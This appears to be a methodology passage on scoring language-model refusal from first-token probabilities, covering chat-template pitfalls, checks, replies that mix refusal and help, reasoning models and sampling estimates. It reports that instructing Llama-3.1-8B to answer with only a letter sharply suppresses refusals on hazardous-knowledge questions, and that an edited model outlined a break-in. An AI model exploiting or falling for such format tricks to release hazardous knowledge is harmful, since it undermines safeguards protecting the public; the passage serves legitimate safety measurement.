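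Scoring Qwen3 takes one more step because the model can reason before replying, inside a block with an opening and a closing tag. When thinking is off, the template adds an empty block after the assistant header, followed by two newlines. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the probabilities after those newlines. Without the empty block, the most likely next token is probably the opening tag, so "I" and "Sorry" would get very little probability even if the model were going to refuse.

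The rest of the prompt also has to match the one used for the decoded replies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice versions of questions it usually refused in open-ended form. Telling the model to answer with only a letter reduced the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. A score read with one set of instructions can therefore be a poor predictor of replies generated with another.

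### Checks before using a score

The quickest check is to decode the ten most likely tokens at the readout position for a few harmful and harmless prompts. They should look like the beginnings of replies, such as "I", "Sorry", "Here" and "The". Other tokens can help locate the mistake:

| Most likely tokens | Probable mistake |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens a header | Missing assistant header |
| Newlines | Missing trailing newlines, or reading too early |
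| Tag that opens a thinking block | Missing empty block, or thinking turned on |
| "can", "'m" or "cannot" | Reading one position late |

The printout should make spaces visible so the researcher can tell which form of "Sorry" the model prefers. The researcher can also score a few prompts of different lengths one at a time and then in a batch. The scores should match, apart from small rounding differences. If only the shorter prompts' scores change, padding is the likely cause.

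The researcher should then generate a greedy reply to each prompt and confirm that the reply's first token ranks first at the readout position. A mismatch can occasionally occur because rounding reverses two nearly equal tokens, or because some generation settings change the ranking by penalizing repeated words. This check can miss a template error if scoring and generation use the same faulty prompt. For example, if the prompt lacks the assistant header, the model may write the header itself, and the header's first token will rank first in both scoring and generation. Decoding the top ten tokens at the readout position would reveal the header token.

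The last check compares the refusal set's probability with how often its tokens begin sampled replies. If the set has a probability of 0.65, between about 58 and 72% of 200 replies should start with one of its tokens. The replies must be sampled at temperature 1, without removing unlikely tokens. At another temperature, the researcher has to rescale the first token's probabilities to match. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, about 11.6% of Llama's replies at temperature 0.7 began with "I", so the average probability of "I" on the same questions, rescaled for that temperature, should be close to that figure. The count should use token IDs, because "In" and "It" also start with the letter "I".

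The same comparison works for phrases and can reveal a spelling missing from the score. If "I can't" begins 30% of 200 sampled replies but scores only 0.18, the 12-point gap is nearly four times the standard error of 3.2 points. Printing the token IDs of those replies would show whether some use a different apostrophe character from the one scored.

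## When the opening words do not settle what the reply does

A reply can open like a refusal and then help, or open like an answer and then refuse. A score based on the opening words is wrong for these replies even if the list of refusal wordings contains every apology the model could write. Surface-form competition is a different problem, in which the score is wrong because the list leaves out some wordings of refusal, and a researcher can add those.

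Suppose a model starts every reply to a prompt with either "I'm sorry" (probability 0.60) or "Sure" (0.40). It refuses in 70% of the replies that begin with "I'm sorry" and 10% of those that begin with "Sure", and helps in the rest. The two openers cover every reply, so the unclaimed mass is zero. The refusal score is 0.60, the probability of "I'm sorry", but the refusal rate is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.46.

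Even if the researcher knew these refusal shares and corrected the score, the opener would still predict individual replies poorly. Predicting a refusal after "I'm sorry" and an answer after "Sure" would be wrong for 22% of replies (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.10).

In ordinary chat models, the opening probably settles most cases. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cites earlier work showing that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. Exceptions are most likely when a model can safely answer part of a request, so a list that is perfectly pure on plainly harmful requests can be less pure on these prompts.

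### Apologies that lead to help and offers that lead to refusal

Howard and colleagues told a labelling model to find the first place where a reply explicitly declines. Their instructions give the example "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", in which the refusal starts at the sixth word. A score for "I can't" or "I cannot" as opening words would miss this reply. A score for the single token "I" would count it, but only because the offer of help also starts with "I".

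The same instructions don't count a reply as an explicit decline if it calls the request illegal or unethical, lectures the user, lists resources or offers a safer alternative without also saying no. Such a reply withholds what the user wanted but contains no refusal phrase, so a longer phrase list wouldn't find it.

An apology can also come before help. OpenAI's GPT-5 opened one sample reply about igniting fireworks with "Sorry—I can't help", then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. It withheld the technical figures the user had asked for, so the reply counts as a refusal if replies are judged by whether they provide what was requested. One of the edited models that Arditi and colleagues studied also declined at the start, but then outlined the break-in the user had asked about.

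### Warnings with partial help

*RefusalBench* shows how common mixed replies can be. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, with each group using the same protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a "dual-use" target. The dual-use targets include toxins and proteins from dangerous pathogens, which matter to legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. The researchers sampled five replies per prompt from each of 19 models at temperature 0.7, and language-model judges sorted the replies into five types.

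Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10%. The table gives the percentage of each type of reply to these prompts for four of those nine models and for Claude Opus 4.7, which refused every time. An indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a modified version of it.

| Model | Direct refusal | Indirect refusal | Partial help | Full help | No usable reply |
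|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.4 | 10.6 | 64.3 | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 36.2 | 59.1 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 2.6 | 4.3 | 32.8 | 58.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.2 | 14.9 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's refusal rate depends heavily on how refusal is defined. The rate is 9.0% under the definition in the paper's methods section, which includes direct refusals and unusable replies. It is 17.0% under the definition used in the results, which includes direct and indirect refusals. Adding partial help to direct and indirect refusals would give 81.3%. A propensity score can't match all three figures, so the researcher has to choose a definition before testing the score.

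A reply can give only partial help for reasons other than refusal. Judges applied the partial help label to replies that addressed the task but left out substantive parts and included caveats. Only 32.4% of the 540 such replies from the nine models had a reason tag for safety policy, misuse or biosecurity. The other available tags included missing information and doubts about the model's abilities, so many caveats may have been unrelated to safety.

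*RefusalBench* also compared its judges with a search for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of 150 replies. The two methods agreed in 97.3% of cases on whether the model had refused, and in all four disagreements the phrase search missed a hedged refusal. This suggests that phrase search works well for clear refusals, but the comparison was yes-or-no, so it didn't test whether phrases can identify partial help.

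Some refusals have no opening words because a filter outside the model blocks the request. *RefusalBench* included 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and all the refusals it recorded for Anthropic's models on these prompts came from content filtering in the service's infrastructure. The model's token probabilities can't show that such a filter will leave the user with no reply.

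### Why stock refusals may become rarer

OpenAI now trains models to give partial help in some cases they would once have refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The first stage of training teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The next stage rewards each reply according to

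reward = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1.

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.6, so training would favour it over the bare refusal. A refusal that includes an explanation and suggests alternatives also gets a higher reward than a bare one.

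OpenAI also changed its rules on what the model may say. For example, the model may now describe common methods of car theft in general terms, but should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm. The change should therefore affect wording most on requests the model can partly answer.

Stock phrases may become rarer as a result. This is an inference from the reward, which measures safety and helpfulness rather than wording. It fits the decline in apologies that Li and colleagues found, although GPT-5's fireworks reply still began with "Sorry". *ALTSTEER* also describes a wider move in safety research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

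### First-token choices and written answers

Researchers had already found large gaps between first tokens and full replies in multiple-choice tests. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 survey questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer a trained classifier extracted from the written reply. Both methods included "Refused" as an option.

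The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and in 13.3% for the largest, with 70 billion. Refusals were an important cause, but a considerable share of the mismatches had other causes. The smallest model refused as many as 51.4% of the survey questions, depending on the instructions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%.

The same problem appeared on MMLU, the set of exam questions. The smallest Llama 2 model's first-token answer differed from its written answer in 51.4% of cases, and its accuracy was 41.0% from the written replies and 34.9% from the first tokens. It refused every question on moral scenarios, but the first-token method still produced an answer to each. For Mixtral, the largest Mistral model in the test, only 9.0% of answers differed and the two accuracies were nearly equal.

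Some of these mismatches occur because the first-token method compares only the option letters, even when the model is much more likely to begin with "Sure" or "I", rather than because the reply changes course. A refusal score that included "I" might have caught many of the refusals that the letters missed. Reporting the total probability of the letters would help separate the two causes, because a mismatch is more likely to reflect a change of course when that total is high.

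The models are also old, and the results depended on the instructions. Telling the models to begin with a letter made the two methods agree more often for five of the six. Showing the largest Llama 2 model an example with the answer "C" made them agree less often. Its first-token choice was then "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

### When the format changes the answer

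Telling a model to reply with a letter can also change whether it refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used 154 questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B had refused in at least six of ten open-ended samples but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When the researchers tested which part of the multiple-choice prompt made the difference, the instruction to reply with a letter cut the model's probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05.

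Every version contained the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". Adding a sentence saying the question was multiple-choice left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. Only the instruction to respond with a letter caused the large drop, and it raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and whether it came from the developer or the user made no clear difference.

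The options were present throughout, so they can't explain the drop. Qwen3-8B behaved in a similar way, though that test used only 40 questions.

The low score may be correct for the prompt that contains the instruction, because that prompt makes the model very likely to give a letter. But 0.05 would be the wrong refusal rate for the same questions in ordinary chat, where the model refused most of the time. Whether the model answered a question correctly in multiple-choice form also didn't predict whether it would refuse that question in open form.

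### Models that reason before replying

Many newer models write a reasoning text before the reply, and different reasoning texts can lead to different outcomes for the same prompt. If r is a reasoning text, the probability of refusing prompt x is an average over all the texts the model might write:

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(refuse | x, r), summed over every reasoning text r.

To estimate this average with a propensity score, a researcher can sample several reasoning texts, read the score at the start of the reply after each one, and take the mean. The score after a single text may be very misleading. Suppose the refusal probability is 0.98 after half of the texts and 0.02 after the other half. The model refuses 50% of the time, but a researcher who samples only one text would think it almost always or almost never refuses.

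Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts like this in all four reasoning models they tested. They sampled five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies after each text. A language model rated each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Ratings varied much less among replies that followed the same reasoning text than among all 25 replies to a prompt. For some prompts, the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to nearly zero.

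A small part of this drop comes from the sample sizes, because five replies tend to show less variation than 25. If a model refused a prompt half the time regardless of its reasoning, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.43 with five replies and 0.49 with 25. This difference is far too small to explain a fall from 0.5 to nearly zero.

The first sentence of the reasoning sometimes nearly settled the outcome. For a request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues started the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with different sentences and sampled 15 continuations of each. The average compliance rating was 0.98 when the sentence treated the request as the model's own question to work out, and 0.00 when it noted that someone was asking the model. They had chosen prompts on which the reasoning mattered most, so differences this large are probably less common on other prompts.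 In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome emerged more gradually during the reasoning.

Because both sentences began with "Okay, so", the first token of the reasoning couldn't have distinguished them. *First Token Matters* (2026) found the same problem inside another reasoning model. In that model's deeper layers, words such as "Okay" became the most likely first tokens whether the model later refused or gave harmful instructions. A score taken before the reasoning begins therefore mostly measures how the model starts its reasoning.

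Turning the reasoning off doesn't solve the problem, because the score then measures P(refuse | x, r) for an empty r, which the model might almost never produce when reasoning is on. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) cut two models' reasoning short and made them answer immediately. The models then refused more often, so a score taken without reasoning could overstate how often they normally refuse.

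Yin and colleagues also tracked refusal through the reasoning with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict refusal from a model's internal activations. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the reply. They called this drop the "refusal cliff". Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop.

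This suggests that even a reading late in the reasoning can be misleading. But the probe is not a token-probability score, and it may partly measure whether the request is harmful. Its training examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests, while the other examples came from ordinary conversations. Yin and colleagues interpret the high values before the drop as an intention to refuse, but those values could also mean that the model has detected a harmful topic.

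Reading the score after the reasoning is the better measure, but it loses much of its cost advantage because the researcher has to generate the reasoning first. The score also removes only part of the sampling error. With k reasoning texts and m replies after each, the variance of the estimated refusal rate is

B / k + W / (k × m),

where B is the variance of the refusal probability between reasoning texts and W is the average variance between replies to the same text. An exact probability of refusal after each text would remove W but leave B. In the example with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, B is 0.23 and W is 0.02. With five reasoning texts, the standard error would be 0.22 if the researcher sampled one reply after each and 0.21 with the exact probabilities. Sampling more reasoning texts would help far more.

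### When a researcher has to sample replies

If a refusal can come anywhere in the reply, a researcher can't compute its probability in a few forward passes. The probability that a particular phrase appears is

P(phrase appears | x) = Σ P(h | x) × P(phrase | x, h),

summed over every text h that could come before the phrase's first appearance. For an opener, h is empty and the sum has one term. If the phrase comes after 20 tokens and the model has two plausible choices for each, there are about a million possible texts before it.

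Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how often prompts drew dangerous instructions from Anthropic's Claude models. In most of their experiments, they computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. That probability excluded sentences that gave the same instructions in a different order, which is a case of surface-form competition.

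For a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues counted replies that contained a telling keyword anywhere. They couldn't compute this efficiently from log-probabilities, so they sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and 500 per prompt for substances where very few prompts had produced the keyword. A keyword isn't enough to tell whether a reply gives partial help, so measuring mixed replies also requires a person or a model to judge them.

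They suggest two ways to reduce the computation needed. One is to stop sampling early for prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. This suits their forecasts, which use only the highest probabilities, but it could bias an estimate of the average refusal rate. The other is importance sampling, which draws replies from a different distribution that produces the behaviour more often. Each reply is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the new distribution. For example, a reply that is ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the original model would count as one-tenth of a reply.

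A researcher can also combine opener probabilities with sampling by forcing the model to start with each opener, sampling the rest of the reply and measuring how often it refuses. In the example with "I'm sorry" and "Sure", sampling 50 replies after each opener would estimate the overall refusal rate with a standard error of 0.042, compared with 0.050 for 100 ordinary samples. If the refusal shares after the two openers were 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 0.70 and 0.10, the standard error would be 0.014, compared with 0.049 for ordinary sampling. Using the opener probabilities therefore reduces the number of samples needed most when the opening words nearly determine whether the model refuses.
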